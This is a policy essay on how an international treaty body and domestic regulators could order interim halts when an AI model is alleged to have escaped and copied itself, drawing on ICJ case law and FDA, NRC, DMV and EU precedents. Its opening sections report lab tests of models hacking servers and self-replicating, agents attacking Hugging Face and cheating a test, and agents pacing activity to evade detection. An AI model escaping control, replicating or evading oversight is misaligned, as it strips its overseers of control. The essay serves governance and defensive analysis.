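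When copies of a system multiply exponentially, the growth factors from successive delays multiply too. If the number of copies doubled every week, one copy would have become 2.4 in the nine days between the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery, and 4,096 in the 84 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. At that rate, the number of copies could grow by a factor of 4.4 in the 15 days California gives a developer to report a breach after noticing it. The proposed 48-hour deadline would reduce that factor to 1.2.

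The number of copies added during an inquiry depends on how many are already running as well as on the growth rate. If one copy is running when the complaint arrives, less than one more is added on average during a five-day inquiry, but if 4,096 are running, more than 2,600 are added in the same period.

To estimate *d*, an investigator needs counts from two dates. If the number of copies rises from N₁ to N₂ over *t* days, then *d* = t / log₂(N₂/N₁). Three copies on a Monday and 12 on the following Sunday would mean two doublings in six days, or *d* = 3. But the estimate will be wrong if investigators find more copies because they searched harder. They should therefore date each copy by when it started running, which the server's records may show, not by when they found it.

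### What laboratory tests have measured

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing them on other computers, and keeping the copies running. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

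That result is less alarming than it looks. A model gets ten attempts at each task and passes if it succeeds once, whereas outside a laboratory any failed attempt might alert somebody. The benchmark also tests each ability separately, while a real escape requires all of them in a row. A model that managed each of four steps 80% of the time would complete all four only 41% of the time, assuming the steps are independent and it gets one try at each. At 50% per step, it would succeed 6% of the time.

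Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence. They told models to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI model there, and counted a run as a success only if the copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs.

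These percentages come from 36 to 47 runs for each model and exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its rate to about 15%. The Claude and GPT models copied another model's weights because they had no access to their own. The openly available Qwen models copied their own weights, and the most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working copy in 33% of runs.

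The same experiments give the best available figure for speed. Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to three more in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. That is about 54 minutes for each new copy. If every copy then made another at that pace, there would be more than 100 million within a day. That number is far too high to use as a forecast, and in a real case a decision-maker has to look for whatever would slow the spread.

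### What slows the growth

Hardware is one limit on how far an agent can copy itself. For the demonstration, the researchers rented machines that each had a suitable processor, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest Qwen model in the study needed two such chips, and the biggest commercial models probably need many more. Most computers that an agent could break into would be unable to run a copy. If the agent could reach only 100 suitable machines, weekly doubling would fill them all in about 47 days, and further delay would add almost no copies.

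Money is another limit. A copy that rents computers has to earn or steal the fees, and one that takes over someone else's computers uses processing time that the owner is paying for and may notice is missing.

Defenders can end an outbreak without a court order if they detect copies and shut them down quickly enough. The number of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before defenders shut it down. In tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate at the third machine in a chain was 6%, so a copy would need about 17 attempts before shutdown to average one successor. At Opus 4.6's rate of 81%, two attempts would be more than enough.

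An agent could try to avoid detection by spreading slowly. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, more capable agents may learn to leave fewer traces and pace their activity. Pacing lengthens the doubling time, so a breach that has stayed hidden for months may well be slow. The paper also describes the danger that an agent becomes more capable as it acquires more computing power. The doubling time would then shorten as the breach went on, and an estimate from the first week would be too optimistic.

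The calculation stops being useful at both extremes. If the outcome is settled within the first hour, no authority can receive a complaint and rule on it in time. Protection then depends on automatic shutdowns set up in advance, and a later order can only save evidence and prevent a second escape. If the owners of the machines have wiped every escaped copy, waiting allows no further spread, and a halt protects only against a new escape. A fast order helps most when copies multiply over days or weeks, provided it can reach the copies already outside.

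### Is rapid spread realistic?

Sceptics can point out that nobody has shown a model spreading out of control in the real world. *Signals in the Noise*, citing AISI's 2025 work, states that current agents are "not yet capable of fully autonomous replication using publicly available techniques". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, and replication is a long workflow. The servers that Air and colleagues set up each had a single flaw that was fairly easy to exploit, and no further defences.

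The Hugging Face attack also falls short of replication. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked how it differed from the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988 and copied itself across the early internet. One difference is that, in OpenAI's account, the agents' access spread but the model itself apparently stayed on computers that OpenAI ran and paid for. If OpenAI had known about the attack, it could have stopped it at any point by ending the test runs.

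The opposing argument is mostly that things have changed quickly. Opus models went from 6% to 81% on the same test in nine months, so AISI's 2025 judgement may already be out of date. Hugging Face was also a real company with a security team. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions against it failed, according to Fortune, but the agents still got in because software can keep trying. A low success rate protects a target only if defenders react to the failures. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved, and that agents developed a universal way to cheat on their test within four hours.

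Two of the missing steps, reaching the weights and attempting replication without being told to, also look closer than they did. The Claude and GPT models in the Palisade tests could not reach their own weights, but on 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over part of the company's internal research systems. That is some way short of stealing weights, but a theft would need that kind of access. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computing cluster. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity, called it a major warning shot that might be the last (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence).

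Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger one of its higher levels of safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. The companies may have made these changes because they consider the danger remote, but the changes mean that an authority cannot assume a developer has tested for it.

On balance, the evidence shows that a strong model can copy itself or another model onto a poorly defended machine that has the right hardware, but not that the copies could keep doubling while people tried to stop them. A treaty body should therefore not presume weekly doubling, or any other rate, just because the alleged breach is replication.

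In the invented case, the body could quickly narrow the range by asking the cloud provider that supplied the traffic logs when the large transfer happened, whether the receiving machines have processors that could run the model, and whether those machines have since sent files of a similar size anywhere else. If the transfer happened three weeks before the complaint and nothing of that size has left the machines, the copies are probably spreading slowly or not at all, and the body has time to hear State B. If the machines sent on several such files within the first day, the body may have only hours. But the provider can see only its own network, so a copy that had reached another company's servers could be spreading from there without appearing in these logs.

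## Deciding what must be shown: the plausibility test

Besides estimating how fast any copies are spreading, the treaty body in the hypothetical case must decide what State A has to show to get an order. No tribunal has settled that question for AI. The closest model is the test the International Court of Justice applies when one state asks it to restrain another.

The Court could not hear the invented case today. It decides disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, often through a treaty clause, and no treaty on AI red lines exists. But a new treaty body might well borrow the Court's test, as other tribunals have borrowed parts of it. *Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice* (Lando, 2018) gives examples from the law of the sea and from an arbitration over the Indus waters.

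### The five conditions

Article 41 of the Court's Statute lets it "indicate" provisional measures to preserve the rights of either side until it gives judgment. The judges worked out the conditions case by case, and an applicant (the state asking for measures) now has to meet five:

1. The Court has jurisdiction prima facie, meaning on a first look.
2. The rights that the applicant claims are plausible.
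3. The measures requested have a link to those rights.
4. Without measures, those rights risk irreparable prejudice, which is the Court's term for irreparable harm.
5. The matter is urgent, because the harm could occur before the final decision.

A court's initial view of its jurisdiction can be wrong. In 1951 the Court ordered interim measures in a dispute between Britain and Iran over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, and a year later it found it had no jurisdiction.

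*Belgium v. Senegal* (2009) clearly shows the link between the right claimed and the measure requested. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, Chad's former head of state, who was living in Senegal. According to a press release from the International Court of Justice, the requested measures would have required Senegal to keep him under surveillance and control. Belgium's claimed right would have been worth little if Habré had left the country.

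### LaGrand: an order within a day

The Court has issued an order in less than 24 hours. The case concerned Karl and Walter LaGrand, two German brothers whom Arizona had sentenced to death. The authorities had not told them that they could contact the German consulate, and the United States later admitted that this breached the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999 and set Walter's execution for 3 pm on 3 March.

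Germany filed its case at 7.30 pm in The Hague on 2 March. The Court's acting president met both sides at nine the next morning, and the United States objected strongly to any order made before the Court had heard it properly. The judges unanimously made an order anyway, according to the International Court of Justice's *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (1999). The United Nations' *ICJ Calls on United States to Take Measures to Prevent Execution* (1999) reports that they had never before ordered measures on their own initiative and without any other proceedings. The Court scheduled the announcement for 7 pm, according to its press release *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America)* (1999), which was 11 am in Phoenix and four hours before the execution was due.

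The order directed the United States to take "all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution. The State Department forwarded it to Arizona's governor without comment. The governor let the execution proceed, although the state's clemency board had recommended a 60-day reprieve. The US Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that such orders were not binding. The Court refused to intervene, and Arizona executed Walter LaGrand that day.

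Germany continued the case, and in its final judgment the International Court of Justice (2001) ruled for the first time that its provisional measures are binding. The English text of Article 41 refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, but the equally authentic French text uses words that mean "must be taken". The judges resolved the conflict by looking at the purpose of the power. The Court exists to settle disputes by binding decisions, and it could not do so if one side were free to destroy what the dispute was about before judgment. The judges also held that an order can be binding even if the Court has no means of enforcing it.

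The judges found that the United States had broken the order, but they did not require it to guarantee a result. The United States had little time and did not have to use powers it lacked, but it could at least have asked the governor for a temporary stay. An order to halt an AI system, if worded the same way, would require State B to use whatever legal powers it had over the developer. If State B had none, as California had none in November 2026, it might comply fully while the model kept running.

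LaGrand was exceptionally fast. The dates below come from Lando and from International Court of Justice documents, including the *Summary of the Order of 13 July 2006* (2006) and the *Summary of the Order of 28 May 2009* (2009). The last column is based on an illustrative assumption that the number of copies doubles every week.

| Case | Request | Decision | Days | Growth at weekly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
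| LaGrand (Germany v. United States) | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | under 1 | 1.1 |
| Jadhav (India v. Pakistan) | 8 May 2017 | 18 May 2017 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Equatorial Guinea v. France | 29 September 2016 | 7 December 2016 | 69 | about 930 |
| Pulp Mills (Argentina v. Uruguay) | 4 May 2006 | 13 July 2006 | 70 | about 1,000 |
| Timor-Leste v. Australia | 17 December 2013 | 3 March 2014 | 76 | about 1,900 |
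| Ukraine v. Russia | 16 January 2017 | 19 April 2017 | 93 | about 10,000 |
| Belgium v. Senegal | 19 February 2009 | 28 May 2009 | 98 | about 16,000 |

The two fastest decisions both concerned prisoners sentenced to death. In LaGrand, the judges knew the hour of the scheduled execution, and nobody disputed it. When a model is alleged to have escaped, there is no known time at which harm will occur, so a court working at its usual pace might take ten weeks over a case that needed a decision in three days.

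### Why look at the strength of the claim at all?

Until the LaGrand judgment, many lawyers thought that the Court should assume the claimed rights existed and ask only whether they were in danger. Judge Abraham argued that this approach was wrong in his separate opinion in Pulp Mills (Abraham, 2006), a case in which Argentina asked the Court to order Uruguay to suspend the building of mills on a shared river. The Court refused, mainly because Argentina had not shown urgency or a danger of irreparable harm. Abraham agreed with the result but thought the Court should have explained how far the strength of Argentina's claim mattered.

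He argued that both sides have rights. The respondent, the state that an order would bind, has at least the right to do anything that international law does not forbid, and an order to stop takes away some of that freedom. When most states believed the Court's orders were only recommendations, a respondent could weigh the merits for itself and ignore a weak order. Now that the orders are binding, the Court cannot restrain one state merely because another says its rights require it. The Court must carry out "some minimum review" of whether the claimed rights exist and are in danger.

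Abraham described a strict and a lenient form of this review. Under the strict form, the applicant must show some degree of probability that it holds the right and that the respondent is likely to infringe it. Under the lenient form, the applicant needs only to show that the right is not "patently non-existent" and that an infringement cannot be clearly ruled out. He doubted that the strict form was necessary, but noted many degrees in between. He summarized the test as requiring a plausible case that the right exists and a reasonable argument that the respondent is injuring it or is about to.

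Likewise, an AI developer that has broken no rule is entitled to run its model, so an order to halt it needs some basis beyond the seriousness of the accusation.

### From plausible rights to plausible breach

The Court adopted the word "plausible" in *Belgium v. Senegal*, but at first it used only half of Abraham's idea. It found that the rights Belgium claimed were "grounded in a possible interpretation" of the UN Convention against Torture, without asking whether Senegal had probably violated them.

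That test is very easy to pass when the right comes from a treaty. Lando points out that if both states have joined the treaty, nobody can seriously doubt that the rights written in it exist. The test then filters out only claims based on unwritten customary law or on a strained reading of the text. State A could pass it by submitting the text of the red-lines treaty.

Lando reads the Court as having also begun to look at the facts in 2016. Equatorial Guinea claimed that France had violated the protection of its embassy by taking measures against a building at 42 avenue Foch in Paris. Everyone agreed that embassies are inviolable, so the judges considered whether the building was plausibly an embassy, and noted that France had acknowledged that some embassy services appeared to have moved there. Lando concedes that another commentator reads the order as only a minimal check that the right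 exists.

The change is clearer in *Ukraine v. Russia* (2017). Ukraine accused Russia of violating a treaty on terrorist financing by funding terrorism itself and by letting others fund it from Russian territory. The treaty's duty to cooperate in preventing terrorist financing applies only to acts that meet its definition of that offence. *Separate opinion of Judge Bhandari* explains that the definition covers a person who provides or collects funds intending them to be used for terrorist acts or knowing that they will be.

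Russia did not deny that certain events had taken place, but denied that they were terrorism. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, the Court refused measures under this treaty because Ukraine had not offered enough evidence to make it plausible that the required intention or knowledge, and the element of purpose, were present. It did order measures under a second treaty, on racial discrimination, because some of the acts Ukraine complained of plausibly met that treaty's definition. The International Court of Justice's *The Court finds that Russia must refrain from imposing limitations* (2017) reports that Russia had to refrain from limiting the Crimean Tatars' representative institutions and ensure that education in Ukrainian was available.

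Intent also mattered in *South Africa v. Israel* (2024), because genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group. South Africa relied on Israel's methods of war in Gaza and on statements by Israeli leaders and officials. The Court took note of both, found the plausibility test met and ordered six measures, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Reinventing an ‘Unfortunate Invention’* (2024). Aharon Barak, the judge Israel appointed for the case, objected that the evidence was less reliable than in an earlier case against Myanmar, where the Court had reports from an independent fact-finding mission.

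Observers can easily read too much into such an order. Palestinians in Gaza may plausibly have a right to protection from genocide even if it isn't plausible that anyone is committing it. If a treaty body ordered a halt because State A's rights under the treaty were plausible, newspapers would probably report that it had found an AI escape plausible. The developer's customers and investors might act on those reports long before the body decided whether there had been a breach. A body that makes an interim order should therefore state whether it has assessed the evidence of a breach.

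### The case against the test, and an alternative

The plausibility test has been criticised as unclear almost since it was introduced. In an opinion published with the International Court of Justice's (2011) order in a border dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, Judge Koroma expressed misgivings about the test, which the Court appeared to have introduced "unwittingly". He could not tell whether an applicant had to show plausible legal rights, plausible facts or both. The Court has still not fully defined the test.

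*Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, an article by a law student, Beamguard, criticises the Court for discussing only some of the five conditions in recent refusals. In *Nicaragua v. Germany* and *Mexico v. Ecuador* it considered only risk and urgency, and in a newer case between Equatorial Guinea and France it considered only plausibility. But Abraham had already answered this criticism by explaining that an applicant must meet every condition, so a court that finds one missing can stop there. This would save time for a tribunal with only hours to rule on an AI system. The newer Equatorial Guinea case also confirms that a request can fail for implausibility alone.

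Other critics worry that reviewing the evidence turns an emergency hearing into a small trial. States may file large amounts of material, and the judges may seem to have made up their minds. Judge Owada raised the danger of prejudging the case in his 2017 opinion in *Ukraine v. Russia*, and thought the Court should require a certainty of 50% or less. Lando acknowledges the risk but does not think prejudgment is inevitable, since the judges can still reach the opposite conclusion after full argument. He also found no sign of delay up to 2017. The three cases in which he thinks the Court reviewed facts took 10, 69 and 93 days, which is within its usual range.

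Beamguard would make the test stricter, requiring both a right grounded in the treaty and a violation that is plausible on the facts. Her main example is a later case between Ukraine and Russia, in which the Court ordered Russia in 2022 to suspend its military operations but later found that it lacked jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims. This example supports only her first requirement, because a closer reading of the treaty in 2022 might have exposed the lack of jurisdiction, but more evidence about events in Ukraine would not have.

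Judge Cançado Trindade wanted to replace plausibility with a test of how vulnerable the affected people were. He complained that each judge felt free to interpret "plausibility" as they liked. Under his test, the Court would look at how grave and urgent the situation was and whether further irreparable harm was possible. This usefully directs attention to the people who would suffer if the Court did nothing, who are not parties to the case and may have no voice in it.

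Völkerrechtsblog summarises two replies. The scholar Anne Peters argues that the Court cannot do without plausibility, because it should assess the victims' vulnerability by how plausible the alleged crimes are. Schondorf argues that a nominal threshold may erode the authority of the Court's orders.

Both replies are stronger when the dispute is about AI. In a war or a prison, a judge can usually identify the people in danger and learn something about their condition. If a model might be copying itself, anyone who depends on a computer network could be in danger, and the accuser can allege harm of any size. Every case would then involve vulnerable people, so the test would not separate a well-founded allegation from an invented one. Vulnerability is more useful for deciding how strong a measure to order once there is some evidence of a breach.

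### What would make an AI breach plausible?

How easily an applicant can meet the plausibility test depends largely on whether the treaty prohibits a capability or an act. If it prohibits building systems that can replicate themselves, an applicant could cite the Palisade tests and have a plausible case on day 0 against the developer of Claude Opus 4.6 or any comparably strong model. The plausibility test would then protect hardly any developers, who would have to argue instead that there was no urgency.

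Under a treaty that prohibits the act of escaping, the same results show only that the accusation is possible. Evidence that a model could replicate itself does not establish that it did so on the occasion alleged. Evidence that it could not would seriously weaken the allegation, though models may behave differently under test.

Ukraine's experience in 2017 shows the risk of making a breach depend on intent. Copies of an AI model do the same damage whether or not the company knew about them, but if a treaty prohibited developers from "knowingly permitting" replication, the applicant would need early evidence of what the company's staff knew. That evidence would be in the company's own messages. South Africa could quote public statements by officials, but an AI company is unlikely to announce that it is letting a model escape.

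The treaty should therefore define a breach without reference to the developer's state of mind, at least for interim orders. Knowledge and intent can matter later, when the body decides on penalties. An interim order is not a punishment and does not decide who was at fault, so it does not treat a company that took every reasonable precaution as a wrongdoer.

Even with intent removed from the definition, State A must still make it plausible that the model started the transfer. The invented treaty forbids systems from copying themselves, so a copy on an outside server is not a breach if an engineer or a thief put it there. State A cannot establish who started the transfer from traffic logs. Its case has the same kind of gap as Ukraine's, since the event is fairly well supported but the element that would make it a breach is not. Drafters could fix this by prohibiting any copy outside the developer's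 control, whoever made it, but that would also cover theft and careless backups, where a halt might do little good.

The word "plausible" could be clearer too. The 2010 arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, require "a reasonable possibility" that the requesting party will succeed on the merits. This standard sets no numerical threshold, but it does require the tribunal to consider the whole case, including the facts. Beamguard argues that a lighter test suits the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea because its mandate is narrow. A lighter test might also suit a body that enforced a single red line, since its mandate would be even narrower. However, a halt could close a company's main business for weeks, which is a reason for more caution in ordering one.

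### The invented case under the five conditions

Jurisdiction should cause little difficulty. Both states have joined the treaty, and State A alleges conduct that the treaty forbids. State B denies the facts, but the body still has the power to hear the case and resolve that dispute. If theft later turned out to be the explanation, the claim might fall outside the treaty, in which case the body would have to end any order it had made.

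The link between the halt State A has requested and its right under the treaty is weaker than State A might expect. Its right is to have systems kept from copying themselves. Cutting the running model's connections to outside machines would protect that right directly, as would ordering State B to help find the copies. Stopping the developer from selling access to customers would help only if the model could escape through that service, and stopping the training of a different model would have no obvious connection to the complaint.

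Irreparable harm depends on whether copies have reached, or could soon reach, machines that nobody can identify. One copy on a known server is recoverable, since the server's owner can isolate it and keep it as evidence. State A does not have to prove that copies will reach unknown machines, but it should do more than point out that any software can spread.

The cloud provider's records matter more for judging urgency than the size of the feared disaster. If the records suggest slow spread or none, the body can probably take ten days, as the Court did in Jadhav, and hear State B properly. If they suggest rapid spread, the body may have to act as quickly as the Court did in LaGrand.

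Plausibility is the most difficult of the five. State A passes the 2009 version of the test because its right plainly exists. It also passes Abraham's lenient version, because nobody can rule out a breach given the logs and the insider's message. It probably fails the strict version for now, because only the insider's untested message suggests that the model acted by itself. Questioning the insider could change that, especially if the insider was in a position to see what happened.

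The body can apply different versions of the test to different measures. Abraham wanted a review of the merits because an order takes away some of the respondent's freedom, and by that reasoning an order that takes away less needs less support. Keeping files is a small burden on the developer, so the lenient version is enough for a preservation order on day 0. A halt should require evidence that the breach itself is plausible, including some reason to think that the model rather than a person made the copy.

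## Deciding how much suspicion justifies a regulator's pause

A treaty body could also learn from regulators that stop an activity first and hear objections afterwards. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can suspend a drug trial by telephone, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue orders that take effect immediately. California took a company's driverless taxis off the road in 2023 without a prior hearing. The European Commission can issue similar orders in competition law, but it hears the company first and takes months. Each regulator requires a different degree of suspicion, partly because some know far more than others about an activity before anything goes wrong.

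### Clinical holds on drug trials

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). The FDA has 30 days to review it before the trial can begin, and can also stop the trial later. *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a clinical hold as an order the FDA issues to the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) to delay a planned study or suspend a current one.

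The main ground for a hold is that people in the trial face an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. The sponsor need not have broken any rule. The FDA can stop a human trial already under way, for example, if a study in rats shows unexpected liver damage. It can also impose a hold if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. Missing information therefore counts against the sponsor, whereas at the International Court of Justice a state with too little evidence doesn't get the order it asked for.

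FDA guidance also describes imposing a hold when there is "credible evidence" that a researcher running the trial has committed serious violations. That is a low threshold, but the agency must still find that people in the trial are at risk, so credible evidence of padded expenses would not be enough.

Under section 312.42 of Title 21, the FDA will try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. When the FDA adopted the rule in 1987, one critic complained that this promise could mean anything from a casual attempt at a phone call to something much more formal, according to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. The agency can impose the hold by telephone, but it must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days.

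To restart the trial, the sponsor must respond to every problem the FDA has identified. The FDA has 30 days to reply once that response is complete. A sponsor that needs a new animal study may therefore wait many months, and the hold does not expire in the meantime.

During a hold, no new patients may join the trial and current patients are expected to stop taking the drug, but the FDA can let them continue if that is safer for them. An order halting an AI model could include a similar exception for, say, a hospital that needs a week to replace the model.

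The FDA must follow more steps to end a drug trial permanently than to put it on hold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must normally propose the termination and give the sponsor a chance to respond, and it generally tries informal talks or a hold first. The agency can impose a hold quickly and on limited evidence partly because a hold leaves the final decision open.

### Nuclear orders and "mere suspicion"

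The NRC normally offers a hearing before an order takes effect. Under section 2.202 of its rules, it can skip that step if it finds that public health, safety or the public interest requires immediate action, or that the violation was wilful. The recipient can demand a hearing afterwards, and the NRC must hold it promptly.

The recipient can also file a motion challenging the order's immediate effect without waiting for that hearing. The recipient must argue that the order, or the need for it to take effect at once, lacks adequate evidence and rests on what the Code of Federal Regulations calls "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The motion must give specific reasons and include affidavits or other evidence. A company could win this motion and resume work but still lose when the NRC considers the whole case.

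The NRC has described "adequate evidence" as reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the charges are true and the order is necessary. This standard is more demanding than Judge Abraham's lenient test, but less demanding than the one the NRC's staff must meet at the full hearing.

That hearing can take a long time to happen. On 4 January 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, from the nuclear industry for five years, with immediate effect, according to its *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015). It accused him of deliberately giving it inaccurate information in 2001 about inspections of the reactor's lid, where acid had eaten a large cavity. A criminal prosecution over the same events then delayed his hearing.

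In 2009 a licensing board, the NRC's internal tribunal, overturned the ban because the NRC staff had not proved that Geisen knew the information was wrong. By then he had served more than three years of the five-year ban. The NRC's commissioners upheld the board's decision in 2010.

A jury had convicted Geisen of making false statements, so he is not a clear example of an innocent person wronged. The jury could convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth, but the NRC's rule required actual knowledge. The case still shows that wilfulness can be a poor measure of urgency, because the NRC made its order take effect immediately more than four years after the statements. It is also another reason to leave intent out of an AI red line.

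The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued, when it proposed the motion against immediate effect, that an accelerated hearing would properly balance private and government interests. The hearing can do that only if it is fast. In 2015 the Commission amended its rules to clarify who has the burden of proof in these challenges and what the presiding officer can do. An AI treaty would also need a date on which an immediate order lapses unless the treaty body renews it, because requiring the hearing to proceed "expeditiously" did little to help Geisen.

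### The Cruise suspension

California's suspension of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, is closer to an AI halt. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test driverless cars. The order took effect at once, as the DMV's rules allow when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety. The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

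Cruise disputed the second reason. The DMV said that at a meeting the day after the crash, Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop. Officials learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the rest of the footage on 13 October. Cruise said it had played the whole video at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, later found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video but that poor internet connections had probably interfered, and that the employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

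Once the DMV had the full video, it could see the danger and did not need to settle what had happened at the meeting before it acted. Every car in the fleet ran essentially the same software, so one accident was evidence about all of them. The same reasoning applies to an AI model, since thousands of running copies use identical weights.

Disclosure matters because a regulator that cannot trust a company's account of one crash has less reason to accept its assurances about the next. But a bad internet connection can look like concealment to the regulator. Misleading answers should therefore strengthen a case for a halt that already has some evidence of danger, but they are weak grounds for a halt on their own.

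The suspension took effect immediately, but the DMV issued it 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the footage. The DMV let Cruise keep testing cars with a safety driver and told it how to regain the other permits, but set no end date. Cruise paused its driverless cars in other states two days later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension was only one of several causes of General Motors' decision, but it illustrates how a temporary order can contribute to lasting damage even when the regulator has good grounds for it.

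### Interim measures in EU competition law

The European Commission can order interim measures only if it finds an infringement of competition law "at first sight" and an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It has used this power only twice since the current rules, Regulation 1/2003, took effect.

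The first order, in October 2019, went to Broadcom, which makes chips for modems and TV set-top boxes. The Commission told it to stop applying certain terms in its contracts with six main customers, citing "strong indications" of anticompetitive practices, according to Digital TV News' *EU imposes interim measures on Broadcom in TV chipset market* (2019). McDermott Will & Emery's *Interim Measures Imposed on Broadcom* explains that the case was urgent because rival chipmakers were likely to lose tenders, including those linked to a new Wi-Fi standard. Broadcom had 30 days to comply, and the order was to last three years.

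The Commission began investigating Broadcom in October 2018, according to College of Europe slides on the case, so its emergency order took about a year. Broadcom replied in writing and had an oral hearing before the decision (Vestager, 2019, *Statement by Commissioner Vestager*). In 2020 the Commission accepted promises from Broadcom and closed the case without finding a breach.

The second order concerns AI directly, although the alleged harm is to competition. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose AI assistants from the business version of WhatsApp. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026. The European Commission opened an investigation on 4 December 2025 and sent Meta its objections on 9 February 2026, and Meta replied on 2 March, according to the Commission's April account. Two days later Meta let its rivals back in for a fee. In May it offered them a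 month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

The Commission decided that, at first sight, the fee had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

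In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera (2026), stressed that the order required no new engineering. Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January. That made the measure easier to justify, and an AI order could sometimes work the same way. If the treaty body suspects a version that a developer released last week, it could order the developer to restore the previous one. Users would lose some performance but keep the service. The order would be pointless if the previous version could escape just as easily.

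Meta calls the order "regulatory over-reach" and says it lets OpenAI and other large companies use a paid product for free, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026). Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, as its lawyers at Slaughter and May confirmed. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order can last until June 2029 if the main investigation takes that long. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal by late November.

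A 2001 case gives Meta some reason for hope. The Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical data, and the court suspended them within months. The court found that the Commission's legal assessment was open to serious doubt and that the harm was not irreparable, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*. The Commission eventually withdrew the measures.

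The Commission took 187 days to issue the order after opening the WhatsApp investigation. That is fast for EU competition law, where infringement investigations take almost four years on average, according to Kirkwood (2026), *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*. It would be far too slow for an escaped model. The number of copies could grow about 75-fold in that time, even if it doubled only once a month.

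National authorities moved faster. Italy's competition authority began its interim measures procedure on 25 November 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. By 10 February, when Kirkwood was writing, Italy and Brazil had secured exemptions from Meta's ban.

The Commission has considered making interim measures easier to impose, and one option is to drop the requirement for a full hearing, according to Paul Weiss (2025). The International Center for Law & Economics objects that lower thresholds would produce more false positives and discourage conduct that helps competition. The strict test guards against those errors, but the Commission cannot meet it and still issue an order within days. It has rarely had to choose between avoiding errors and acting that quickly, because markets usually change over months.

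### Comparing the triggers

| | What the regulator must find | Does the company get a hearing first? | How the pause can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clinical hold | Unreasonable and significant risk to people in the trial, or too little information to assess it | Informal talks, unless the danger is immediate | The sponsor answers every problem, and the FDA replies within 30 days |
| NRC immediate order | Adequate evidence, plus a wilful violation or a need to protect the public | No | A motion against immediate effect, or a full hearing |
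| California DMV suspension | Unreasonable risk to public safety, among other grounds | No | The company meets the DMV's conditions |
| EU interim measures | A breach at first sight, plus an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition | Yes, in writing and orally | A final decision, a court ruling or the order's expiry |

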